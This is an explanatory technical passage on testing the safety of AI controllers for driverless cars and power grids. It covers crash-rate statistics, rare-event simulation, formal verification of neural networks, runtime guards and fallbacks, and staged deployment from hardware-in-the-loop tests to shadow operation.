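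The choice of human benchmark also has a large effect. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90% lower than the local figure but would be only 66% lower than the Phoenix figure. Waymo weights its benchmark by where its cars drive, though it lacks the data to adjust for time of day. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human benchmark, instead of 82% lower.

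Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes distracted drivers and old cars, so the comparison mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car, but it doesn't apply to Waymo's claim, which is about the effect of replacing the drivers now on those streets. Nobody can yet calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles people drive in that state.

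It is still unclear whether Waymo's fleet has a lower death rate than the national one. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, and even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the RAND report's 275 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. Detecting a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles, or more than 50 years at the fleet's latest pace of about 50 million miles a quarter. If the true death rate were 80% below the national one, about 580 million miles would give an 80% chance of showing that it is lower, and the fleet would reach that total in another year and a half.

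Waymo's death rate can't be inferred from its injury rate using the ratio of deaths to injuries in human drivers' crashes, because the mix of crashes is too different. Waymo has cut rear-end collisions by 48% but crashes at intersections by 96%, so rear-end collisions make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers.

A low total can also hide a shift in risk from one group to another. The safety researcher Phil Koopman, in another post in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread, lists such shifts among the reasons why a net failure rate doesn't fully measure safety. Waymo's injury figures show no sign of a shift in risk to people outside cars, with 93% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians, 86% fewer injuring cyclists and 82% fewer injuring motorcyclists. Nobody can check this for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless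 mileage.

All this evidence arrived after release. A developer with a new controller and no fleet has to estimate rare failures in simulation.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Plain simulation draws scenarios in their natural proportions and counts failures. The relative error of the estimate, its typical error divided by the true rate, is

√((1 − p) ÷ (p × n))

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes 100 million runs, or more than three years of computing at one second per run.

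Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test than in reality and gives each run a weight to correct for it. As *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) sets out, the weight is a ratio of two probabilities:

weight of a scenario = its probability in real operation ÷ its probability in the test

failure rate ≈ sum of the weights of the failed runs ÷ total number of runs

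In the ideal case, one test run in ten fails and every failed run has the same weight, 0.00001. The relative error then depends on the one-in-ten rate, and 900 runs are enough to reduce it to 10%. About 90 of them fail, so the estimated failure rate is 90 × 0.00001 ÷ 900, or one in a million. The computing time falls from three years to 15 minutes.

In practice, the weights are unequal. Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 leaves a gap of less than 10 metres, and the tester makes half the test runs that close. Each close run then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, and each of the others has a weight of about 2. If 50 close runs out of 1,000 total runs end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is one in 100,000 cut-ins. One more crash, in a run with an ordinary gap, would add 2 ÷ 1,000 and make the estimate about 200 times larger. A report that uses this method should therefore state the largest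 weight among the failed runs, because an estimate that depends mostly on one run is very unreliable.

### The failure type that the sampler never visits

The estimate is worse when the sample never includes the crash with the large weight. Suppose that, on each run, a car has a one in a million chance of hitting a vehicle that cuts in close and a nine in a million chance of hitting a lorry standing just past a bend. The tester knows about the cut-ins and builds a sampler that produces only those. After 900 runs, the tester estimates a failure rate of one in a million, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million, but the true rate is ten in a million.

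The tester cannot detect this error from the results. The interval measures how much the estimate would vary if the tester repeated the same procedure, and every repetition would leave out the lorries. With 90,000 runs, the interval narrows to between 0.98 and 1.02, but it is still centred on the wrong number.

One remedy, described in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, is to build the sampler from several components, each centred on the most likely scenario in one dangerous region. This works only for regions that have already been found, so failures from stress tests are the natural starting points.

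Yang and colleagues keep a share ε of the mixture for ordinary scenarios. This also helps in estimating a rate, because no weight can exceed 1 ÷ ε, or 10 if ε is 10%. But 900 runs would then include only about 90 ordinary ones, and the chance that the controller met a lorry and failed in any of those is below 0.1%.

A safeguard that needs less computation is to run some plain simulation alongside the sampler. A million ordinary runs should produce about one failure if the sampler's estimate of one in a million is right, and about ten if it has missed the lorries. This can reveal an error that large, though measuring the rate precisely by plain simulation would take about a hundred times as many runs.

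### Subset simulation

A tester who doesn't know where the failures are can approach them in stages. Subset simulation, which engineers developed for rare structural failures, splits one very unlikely event into a chain of fairly likely ones. It uses the signed margin by which a run meets its requirement:

1. Run 1,000 ordinary scenarios and find the margin that separates the worst tenth from the rest.
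2. Start from those 100 scenarios and make small random changes to them. Accept or reject each change by a rule that keeps the natural proportions, and reject any change that brings the margin back above the threshold.
3. When there are 1,000 scenarios below the threshold, find the worst tenth of these and set a new, lower threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, where the controller fails, and multiply the shares together.

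If reaching a failure takes six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The first stage takes 1,000 runs and each of the other five adds 900, for a total of 5,500. The relative error would be about 23% if all the scenarios were independent, but it is larger in practice because a scenario and its altered copies resemble each other.

The method can also miss a type of failure by discarding the relevant scenarios at the first threshold. A tester who measured the margin only by line loading would rank a day with light flows and high voltage, like the day of the Iberian blackout, among the safest and discard it at step 1. The same problem arises with driving software that passes a hard case but fails an easier one, because a scenario with a comfortable margin may be very similar to one that ends in a crash. Repeating the whole procedure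 with a different measure of margin is a useful check.

### Dense reinforcement learning

The methods described so far suit scenarios that a few numbers can describe. In traffic, every nearby driver makes a new choice many times a minute, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all those choices. The more choices there are, the more the weights vary between runs. Suppose each choice the sampler alters multiplies the weight by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The weights still average 1, but their average square, which largely determines how many runs the tester needs, is about 2 with three altered choices and about 5 billion with 100.

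The sampler therefore has to leave traffic alone almost all the time and intervene only at the few moments that affect whether a crash happens. Ordinary reinforcement learning has great difficulty finding those moments. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) names this problem and distinguishes it from the better-known curse of dimensionality, which comes from having too many variables. If one drive in a million ends in a crash and each drive has 1,000 steps, the training data contains one crash per billion steps on average, and the rest is mostly noise.

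Feng and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in *Nature*. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) explains how a later version works. Training begins from dangerous situations. The program deletes the non-critical steps from each recorded run and joins the critical ones, so a drive of 1,000 steps might become a chain of ten. It then passes the reward for a crash back along the shortened chain. The trained policy controls the surrounding vehicles, and the tester weights each result as in other importance sampling.

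Feng and colleagues reported that their method evaluated vehicles 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. They also ran a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track. These tests covered the car's real hardware and control, but the surrounding traffic, including the vehicles that threatened it, was simulated.

The speedup is relative to plain simulation with the same traffic model, so the accelerated test reaches the same answer sooner, including any error caused by that model. The estimate also depends on what counts as critical. Suppose a car sometimes swerves to avoid a shadow on an empty road. A program that measures danger by the distances and speeds of nearby vehicles will classify that moment as uncritical, so the test will never place other vehicles where the swerve could cause a crash.

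Later work tries to fit the sampler to the particular controller. The 2024 paper's method adjusts the sampler as test results come in, while Yang and colleagues correct a failure predictor that they first trained on a stand-in for the controller. Because ordinary runs can outnumber failures by more than a million to one, they suggest training on equal numbers of each. A form of the curse remains, because the predictor can learn only from the kinds of failure that the stand-in had.

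### Simulated years per blackout

For a grid, the natural measure of failure is simulated years per blackout. Suppose a grid operator accepts at most one blackout caused by the controller per 100 years. By the 3/n rule, the controller must run for 300 simulated years without causing a blackout. A year has 105,120 five-minute steps, so at a hundredth of a second per step the test takes about 88 hours on one computer. Measuring a rate of one blackout per 100 years to within 10% takes 100 blackouts, or 10,000 simulated years, which is feasible on a hundred machines.

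Computing power is therefore a smaller obstacle than it is for cars, at least with power-flow simulation. The weak point is the derivation's assumption of independence. If the 300 years reuse three recorded years of weather a hundred times each, the random line trips are new in every repetition, but the weather isn't. A winter storm that comes once in 20 years has an 86% chance of not appearing in a three-year record. If it doesn't appear, the controller never faces it, however many years the tester simulates.

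Neighbouring days are not independent. In the extreme case, a cold spell makes all seven days of a week pass or fail together. Then 3,000 simulated days amount to only about 430 separate trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one day in 1,000 to about one in 143. When a hazard lasts that long, testers should count each weather system, or at least each week, as one trial. The simulator's errors affect every simulated year, so simulating more years doesn't average them out.

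Controllers that run the same software can fail together. Suppose two neighbouring regions each have a controller that fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both controllers fail on the same day once in a million days. If they run the same software and a weather front brings both regions the same unusual flows, both may fail together as often as once in 1,000 days. Each controller's failure rate is the same in both cases, so squaring a correct estimate for one controller can badly understate the chance of losing both. The same problem applies to a robotaxi fleet, where a citywide power cut can trigger the same defect in thousands of cars.

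### What an update does to the evidence

Strictly speaking, changed software is a new controller, so n goes back to zero. The figures for 271.3 million miles are averages over every version Waymo has run, weighted by how far each one drove. Waymo uses a separate assessment to decide whether a release is safe enough before it goes on the road.

How much this matters depends on the outcome being measured. Suppose the newest version has driven 10 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 38 injury crashes over that distance, and a version as good as the past average would have had about seven, so 10 million miles is enough to show whether the new version still beats the human rate. It is too few for serious injuries. Even if there were none, the upper limit on the version's rate would be 0.3 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.21. The version would need about 14 million miles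 without a serious injury to show that it beats the human rate. That would take roughly four weeks at the fleet's recent pace, and the developer may have replaced the version by then.

Discarding all the evidence from earlier versions seems wasteful when an update changes only a few lines of code. A crude compromise is to give the old runs less weight than new ones. A tester who needs 30,000 clean runs might count 100,000 old clean runs at one fifth weight and add 10,000 new ones. But no measurement determines that weight, and anyone who wants the controller to pass can argue for one half instead.

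A Bayesian calculation puts the assumption where others can check it. Suppose two of a developer's last 40 updates introduced a serious defect, so the starting probability for the next one is 5%. Suppose also that such a defect causes a failure in one run in 1,000, and that the old version's long record makes failures negligible otherwise. A defective update has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 runs, so after 3,000 clean runs

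probability of a defect = (0.05 × 0.05) ÷ (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.26%

Someone who ignored the track record and started at 50% would need about 5,900 clean runs to reach the same figure, so the track record saves about half the testing. Clean runs are much weaker evidence against subtle defects. If a defect causes a failure only once in 10,000 runs, 3,000 clean runs lower its probability only from 5% to 3.8%.

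The case is strongest when the developer can also show what the update left unchanged. Testers can feed recorded drives to the new version and compare its decisions with the old version's. If the decisions match at every step, the drive would have gone the same way, so the old result holds for the new version. Suppose the versions differ on 20,000 out of a million failure-free drives. If testers simulate those 20,000 with the new version and all of them pass, it has a record of a million failure-free drives, only 2% of them simulated. The prior probability of a defect then has to cover only the situations in which the two versions make different decisions.

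This argument suits a changed rule or threshold better than a retrained neural network. Retraining usually alters every output slightly, so the tester has to decide how small a difference to ignore, and even small steering errors can grow once the car acts on them. The developer may also have trained the new version on the same drives, in which case its good behaviour there is weaker evidence about other roads. Testers also can't safely assume a 5% starting probability for retrained policies, since the walking robot that Kang and colleagues retrained did worse in some later tests.

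Grid testers can compare two versions of a controller more directly by running both through the same simulated years, with identical demand, weather and line trips. Suppose the old version has 100 blackouts in 10,000 years and the new one has 94. If the versions ran through separate random years, the difference of six would have a typical error of about 14, so it could easily be due to chance. If they ran through the same years, the tester might find that 90 blackouts happened with both versions, and that the update prevented ten and caused four. The typical error would then be under four. This still wouldn't prove that the new version is better, but the tester could investigate the four new blackouts before release.

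## Proving limits on behaviour and testing the fallback

Test runs without failures can show that a controller rarely fails, but an untested input may still make it fail. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody tested. A program can often find a proof in seconds for a neural network with a few hundred units, but it is hard even to write down what to prove for a network that processes camera images in heavy rain. Developers who can't prove enough about a controller can put a simple checker between it and the physical system, with a fallback that takes over when the checker raises an alarm. They then have to test the checker and the fallback.

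### Bounding a small network by hand

Each hidden unit in a neural network adds up weighted inputs. In a common design, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), it then replaces a negative total with zero. Take an invented controller that reads the loadings of two lines, A and B, rescaled so that 0 means 90% of the limit and 1 means 100%. It has two hidden units:

first unit = max(0, A + B)

second unit = max(0, A − B)

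score = first unit − second unit + 0.5

The controller acts if the score is above 0. The tester wants to prove that it acts for every A and B between 0 and 1.

Interval bounds carry the lowest and highest possible values through the network, one layer at a time:

1. A + B is between 0 and 2, and so is the first unit.
2. A − B is between −1 and 1, so the second unit is between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest score combines the lowest first unit with the highest second unit: 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

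A lower bound of −0.5 doesn't settle the question, because the real scores may all be higher. In this example, the lowest score the network can produce is 0.5. The bound is lower because the calculation combines a value of 0 for the first unit with a value of 1 for the second, and these can't occur together. The first unit is 0 only when A and B are both 0, while the second is 1 only when A is 1.

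Branching tightens the bound by treating the second unit's two states separately. If A is at least B, the score is (A + B) − (A − B) + 0.5 = 2B + 0.5. If A is less than B, the second unit is 0 and the score is A + B + 0.5. The score is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the controller always acts.

A program can also split the input ranges. Cutting the range of A in half raises the lower bound to 0, and cutting it into quarters raises it to 0.25, which is enough. Splitting works for a few inputs but not for the thousands in an image.

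Mixed-integer programming hands the branching to a general optimiser. It gives the second unit, h, a switch r that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and adds four conditions:

h ≥ A − B, h ≥ 0, h ≤ A − B + (1 − r), h ≤ r

With r = 1 the constraints force h to equal A − B, and with r = 0 they force it to be 0. The optimiser first lets r take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound of 0 for the score. It then tries r = 0 and r = 1 separately, which raises the bound to 0.5. The two 1s that limit h from above come from the interval bounds on A − B. Replacing them with 10 would lower the optimiser's first bound to −4.5, and in a large network such loose limits would leave it many more cases to work through. Interval bounds are therefore a useful first step, even though they are loose.

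### Results for aircraft and grid networks

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could in theory require 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that real networks can need far fewer. They studied 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, designed to replace the lookup table in ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks took up less than 3 megabytes, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for the table. Reluplex adjusts the values of the units first and branches only on those it has to keep correcting. After it branched on about 10% of the units, the bounds often fixed the rest.

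One requirement was that a network must never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under stated conditions. Reluplex proved one version of this for 42 networks in about eight hours. It proved another requirement for 41 networks in four and a half days, but ran out of time on the remaining four. It found a real counterexample to a different requirement after 11 hours.

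Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) applied the method to power grids in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. One of their networks has 150 hidden units and predicts whether a nine-bus grid would remain secure after losing any one of six lines. It classified 98.3% of test cases correctly, but misclassified 11 of 1,174 insecure cases as safe. For a given operating point, mixed-integer programming finds the largest surrounding region in which the network's classification can't change. This took 5.5 seconds on average. After the researchers set 80% of the network's weights to zero and retrained it, the time fell to 0.3 seconds, but the number of insecure cases misclassified as safe rose to 15.

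Within the guaranteed region, the network's answer is constant but not necessarily correct. If the network classifies an insecure point as safe, the method can prove that the network makes the same mistake all around that point. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore compare the regions with a conventional security calculation.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed in the annual verification competition. Each query tests whether one network meets one requirement for every input in one set. The table shows the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines a refined form of bound propagation with branching on graphics processors.

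| Network | Queries | Proved | Refuted by a counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft instructions | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Prediction of a grid's operating point | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photo classification, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu query within the limit of 116 seconds each. Part of that gain since 2017 comes from faster hardware.

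The grid queries test whether predicted generator outputs and voltages meet the limits on lines, generators and voltage, within a tolerance, when demand varies around a known case. The designers chose the size of the variation so that a simple gradient attack found no violation. α,β-CROWN still found violations in six queries, which a tester relying on that attack would have missed. However, each query covers a single prediction rather than a day of operation.

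A network's size is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. Some queries on the 138-million-parameter network let only one pixel change. The traffic sign networks have fewer than 2 million parameters, and the best recognises 96% of German test images. Yet no tool could prove for any of the chosen images that the answer would stay the same when each pixel value changed by at most one unit.

### From one decision to a closed loop

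A proof about one decision does not cover how that decision affects the next observation. One way to cover a closed loop is to calculate every state the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. But errors in the bounds compound, so if each step makes the calculated range another 5% too wide, the range is about 130 times too wide after 100 steps.

The alternative is to find a set of safe states that the system can't leave. Suppose the steering policy reduces a car's offset from the lane centre by a fifth at each step, and gusts can then add up to 5 centimetres. If the offset is at most 50 centimetres, the next offset is at most 0.8 × 50 + 5 = 45 centimetres. A car that starts within the 50-centimetre limit therefore stays within it at every future step, so one check is enough. The same check fails for a limit of 20 centimetres, because the next offset could be 21.

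Two of the competition's benchmarks work this way, building the physical system's equations or a learned approximation of them into the network under test. One has control tasks with two to six state variables, and the best tools settled all 12 queries. The other concerns the stability of a simulated drone. Two tools settled all 80 of its queries, and no other tool proved any. Both benchmarks use small systems with simplified physics, and none of the competition's benchmarks covers a grid controller in a closed loop.

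### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) gives developers a common procedure. They model the system mathematically, write the requirement as a mathematical statement, and apply a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. They must define the domain, the set of possible inputs, by clearly stated attributes. A claim of stability must specify at least the input values, the output values and the expected property. It must hold throughout the domain, so passing on a test dataset isn't enough.

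The standard distinguishes local properties, which concern changes to one sample, from global properties, which concern every possible input. Proving a local property for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't prove it for other photographs. Global properties are easier to write for aircraft collision avoidance, where the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, than for images, where a single pixel has no meaning on its own.

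Tjhay and colleagues connect their tests of a congestion controller to this standard. They treat the number of changed actions as a measure of stability, and survival time as a measure of reachability, which concerns the states a system can enter. But both figures come from simulated runs, so they don't establish either property for the whole domain. They also note that the standard was written mainly for tasks such as classification and provides no performance metrics for its properties. A developer who follows it may still have no threshold for deciding whether the proved region is large enough.

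The tester should also require a stable output only in regions where the right action stays the same. A controller that should act at 95% loading, for example, has to change its output at that point.

### What the proof leaves out

A verifier works on a mathematical model of the network, while the controller's processor rounds every number. On the 50 adaptive cruise control queries, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one query received both a proof and a counterexample. No tool lost points, probably because a rule accepts counterexamples that miss the output condition by up to 0.0001. The rule allows for rounding, which can decide such close cases. A tester can avoid the problem by proving the requirement with a margin larger than any rounding error.

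Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries in an image benchmark, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT's result may be a real advance or a bug, because ACT had ten faulty results on other benchmarks and this one contains almost no queries with known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. Testers should confirm important proofs with a second, independent tool and run every counterexample on the actual controller.

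The set of inputs a proof covers is a bigger limitation for vehicles. If every pixel can change by up to two brightness levels out of 255, the set excludes rain, because a single drop on the lens can change a patch of pixels by 100 levels. Raising the limit to 128 levels would admit a uniformly grey image, which no network could classify. One competition benchmark models camera movement directly, but with shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in less than a millionth of a second.

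In another benchmark, a second network generates distorted images of handwritten digits, and the proofs cover every image it can produce within a given range. Developers could use the same method for images of rain, but the proof would cover only the generated rain. They would still have to compare it with real rain, as they would with any simulator.

The requirement may also permit something dangerous. In the competition's object detection queries, a network passes if at least one box still identifies the right object. A network could pass and still detect a car that isn't there, making the vehicle brake. The opposite problem arose when Reluplex showed that 35 aircraft networks broke one requirement. Engineers later decided the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous instruction. That may well be right, but anyone who relaxes a requirement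 after a failure should justify the change separately.

### Guarding a controller nobody can prove safe

A runtime guard checks the controller's proposed action, or the state of the system, before the action takes effect. If the check fails, a fallback takes control. For a car, the guard might compare the gap ahead with the stopping distance, and the fallback might brake. For a grid, the guard might calculate the power flows that would result from a proposed switching action, and from losing any single line afterwards. Rejecting the action may be enough when the grid is lightly loaded, but if a line is already overloaded, the fallback has to relieve it, for instance by reducing generation.

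Engineers can often prove limits on the behaviour of these simple parts. For example, if the guard always triggers while the car still has room to stop, the car will stop in time whatever the controller proposes, as long as the sensors, brakes and delays are no worse than assumed.

Testers look for missed alarms by giving the guard dangerous proposals, starting with the failures found in stress tests. They can also replace the controller with a policy trained to cause a crash despite the guard. If the guard catches all of 3,000 independent dangerous cases, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 cases of that kind (the 3/n rule).

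False alarms have to be much rarer, because the guard makes so many checks. The vehicle claim set out earlier allows needless hard braking less than once in 2 million kilometres. At 50 kilometres an hour, that is 40,000 hours of driving, and a guard that checks ten times a second makes 1.44 billion checks in that time. Suppose one reading in 1,000 is wrong and the guard brakes only after three alarming readings in a row. If the errors are independent, the guard brakes needlessly about once in a billion checks, slightly more often than the claim allows. Errors from the same sensor usually come in clusters, so the real rate would be higher. Waiting for more readings would reduce false alarms but delay the fallback.

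Testers should also record every time the guard intervenes. In Grid2Op, a controller can keep the grid running for a simulated month partly because the simulator blocks its mistakes. If the guard on the real grid is weaker, the result won't carry over.

### Time to take over

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour towards a pedestrian and must stop at least 1 metre short. The guard needs up to 0.3 seconds to collect three readings. Switching to the fallback takes 0.1 seconds, and the brakes need another 0.2 seconds to reach full force. The car covers 8.3 metres in those 0.6 seconds, then 13.8 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared. With the 1-metre gap, the guard has to start collecting the three readings at least 23.1 metres from the pedestrian.

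If the developer had counted only the braking distance and the gap, the guard would trigger at 14.8 metres and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 36 kilometres an hour. A person who needs five seconds to look up and brake can't serve as the fallback here, because the car would travel 69 metres before it began to slow.

An overloaded line gives more time. Suppose a line is at 70 °C and must stay below 80 °C. Another line trips, and the extra current would eventually heat the first line to 100 °C. With an invented time constant of 15 minutes, its temperature after t minutes is

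100 − 30 × e^(−t ÷ 15)

It reaches 80 °C after 6.1 minutes. In the workflow that Tjhay and colleagues describe, the dispatcher gets grid readings every five minutes, so an overload that begins just after one reading may go unnoticed for almost five minutes. Suppose the dispatcher then takes three minutes to check and carry out a switch, while an automatic fallback takes half a minute.

| Time between readings | Fallback | Longest delay | Highest temperature | Result |
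|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Dispatcher | 8 minutes | 82.4 °C | Fail |
| 5 minutes | Automatic | 5.5 minutes | 79.2 °C | Pass |
| 1 minute | Dispatcher | 4 minutes | 77.0 °C | Pass |

Faster readings would help the dispatcher more than faster decisions, since even an instant decision could come five minutes late. But if the line starts at 74 °C, it reaches 80 °C in 3.9 minutes and all three arrangements fail. Takeover tests therefore have to start from the worst conditions in the operating domain and measure the whole delay, from when the danger begins to when the fallback takes effect.

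### Faults shared by controller and guard

Suppose a controller proposes something dangerous on one day in 1,000 and the guard misses one dangerous proposal in 100. If these failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through on one day in 100,000. Now suppose that a tenth of the controller's failures come from a faulty sensor that the guard also uses, and that the guard misses all of those. Dangerous actions then get through on about one day in 9,000, which is about 11 times as often.

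A guard that checks the distance to every object on the perception software's list can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from the list. On the grid, a false flow reading, a wrong line limit or an error in a shared grid model will mislead both the controller and the guard.

Testers can look for these faults by listing everything the two programs share, including sensors, clocks, power supplies, maps and grid models. They then make each item fail while the controller is doing something dangerous, and check whether the guard still triggers. Giving the guard its own radar, or a meter at the other end of the power line, removes some shared faults. The fallback needs the same test, because detecting the danger in time doesn't help if the fault that caused the controller's error has also disabled the brakes.

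## Moving from simulation to hardware and live trials

A proof that a car will stop in time relies on assumptions about its sensors, brakes and delays, which can only be checked by testing real equipment. Developers therefore move a controller towards real use in stages, each exposing it to something that earlier stages left out. Testers should write down the conditions for starting and stopping each stage before it begins, because afterwards there will be pressure to explain failures away.

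The conditions in this table are examples. A real plan would add numbers taken from the claim.

| Stage | What it adds | Start when | Stop if | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real hardware, simulated plant | Real processors and message delays | The final software has passed its simulated tests | A response misses its deadline, or a command exceeds an equipment limit | Late or lost messages, wrong units |
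| Test grid or closed track | Real physics and worn parts | The fallback has worked on the real hardware | The guard misses a danger, or the simulator's error exceeds its stated limit | Sensor drift, weak brakes, sticking switches |
| Shadow operation | Live data in natural proportions | The controller has no way to send commands | A command reaches live equipment | Old readings, zeros from dead meters |
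| Advice to a human | People's use of the output | Engineers have explained every serious disagreement in shadow operation | Operators accept dangerous advice | Advice that comes too late or is too hard to check |
| Supervised action | Real consequences of the controller's choices | Supervisors have taken over in time in drills | A supervisor has to prevent serious harm, or takes over too late | Errors that build up, confusion over who is in control |
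| Limited release | Operation without a supervisor | The supervised trial has run its full length with no unexplained takeovers | Serious harm occurs, or the guard intervenes more often than predicted | Rare conditions, copies that fail together |

Vehicles and fast frequency controllers skip the advice stage because they act too quickly for anyone to review each action.

After a stop, the tester should find the cause, add a test for it at the earliest stage that could have caught it, and restart testing from that stage. If a live trial reveals a wrong unit, for example, the hardware tests need to cover all the other units before the trial resumes.

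### Real hardware, simulated plant

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the controller runs on the computer it will use in service, while a simulator stands in for the grid or the car. The simulator calculates what happens in the next fraction of a second, sends the controller the resulting measurements, and applies the command it returns. The simulator runs in real time, so a late command takes effect late. An ordinary simulation usually pauses until the controller responds, which hides the delay.

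Testers can also connect real power equipment to the simulator. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes such a test of an AI controller that coordinates inverters, batteries and other devices. The researchers connected it to commercial inverters and checked whether it still worked when messages arrived late, a problem that simulations can miss.

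Delay can make an otherwise stable controller unstable. Suppose the voltage is 5% too high, and at each step the controller applies a correction equal to the error in its latest reading. With current readings, one correction removes the error. If every reading is one step old, the controller repeats the correction before the effect of the first one appears in its readings, and the voltage keeps swinging between 5% too high and 5% too low. With readings two steps old, the swings grow, reaching 10% too low and then 20% too high.

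*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2025) gives the example of a battery controller that should respond within a second but whose data takes five seconds to arrive. It also notes that some grid instruments report 30 times a second, others every four seconds, and weather stations every five minutes. If a controller treats the latest values as simultaneous, it may act on a combination of values that never occurred. A reading of zero may also mean that a sensor is offline.

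A unit or sign error can pass every simulated test if the simulator and the controller share the same convention. If the controller sends a charging command of 2, meaning megawatts, to a battery that expects kilowatts, the battery charges at a thousandth of the intended rate. A reversed sign makes the battery discharge, which adds to the overload the charging was meant to relieve.

A controller can score well despite a fault that appears only on the platform where it is installed. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a competition controller that used sensitivity factors, which depend on the grid's layout. In the developers' own runs, the controller recalculated these factors for the current layout at every step, but on the competition's platform it recalculated them from a software object that the platform did not update. It still completed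 189 of the 208 week-long runs in the final test. To catch such faults, a tester can feed identical recorded inputs to the development and installed versions and compare their intermediate values as well as final actions.

### Test grids and closed tracks

A physical test grid adds real weather, ageing switchgear and protection relays. Idaho National Laboratory has one that can operate at up to 138 kilovolts, a transmission-level voltage. Huffman (2025) reports in *TAIGR* that the laboratory launched the Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR) initiative to identify and reduce the risks of AI in grid management. Utilities, vendors, regulators and academics attended a two-day workshop in 2025, where many vendors acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate these risks.

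INL and industry partners responded with AMARANTH (Artificial Intelligence Management and Research for Advanced Networked Testbed Hub), a project funded by the US Department of Energy. TAIGR is to be a voluntary programme, modelled on an existing one that tests industrial control systems for security weaknesses. In August 2025, its working groups had not yet developed their test procedures.

Web searches have found no published test results from TAIGR or AMARANTH since then. INL has published guidance on adopting AI. In September 2025, Stewart and colleagues wrote that there was no standardised way to test AI for safe grid deployment under all scenarios. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) offers utilities a five-step self-assessment of their readiness for AI, which helps with planning but does not test a controller.

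Other US laboratories have announced test facilities. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, which tests language models and AI agents in simulated or real operating environments. It makes a scenario harder until the model fails. The announcement gives no results.

Even a full-scale test grid has far fewer substations than a national network, so it can't show how the effects of a bad switching action would spread across hundreds of substations. It is better suited to finding equipment faults and checking the simulator.

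Closed tracks have a similar role. Testers can repeatedly send a soft dummy across a car's path when the car has worn tyres or hot brakes, or when the track is wet. They can also check the effects of sensor wear. If a loose mounting turns a lidar by one degree, the software misplaces a pedestrian 40 metres ahead by 0.7 metres, and may register someone in the lane as being on the pavement. But testers can't do enough runs on a track to measure rare failures. By the 3/n rule, 100 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate in those conditions is below about 3%.

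### What shadow operation cannot show

In shadow operation, the controller receives live data and chooses actions, but they are not carried out. The existing operators or drivers remain in charge. This exposes the controller to missing readings, bad forecasts and unusual days as often as they occur in real operation, with no risk to the public.

Shadow operation hides errors that would build up in real use because the new controller's commands never take effect, as in a test on recorded driving. Suppose a battery starts at 60% charge and must keep 10% in reserve. At every five-minute step, the new controller's commands would discharge it by two percentage points too much. In shadow operation, the existing controller keeps the charge near 60%, so the log shows only small, harmless errors. If the new controller were in charge, the battery would reach its reserve limit after 25 steps, or just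 over two hours, and might have no usable charge left for the evening peak.

A high rate of agreement with human operators can hide the same problem. If a controller agrees with them on 99% of steps and disagreements are independent, it has a 6% chance of agreeing on all 288 steps in a day. On the other 94% of days, it would have changed the grid at some point in a way the live data can't reflect.

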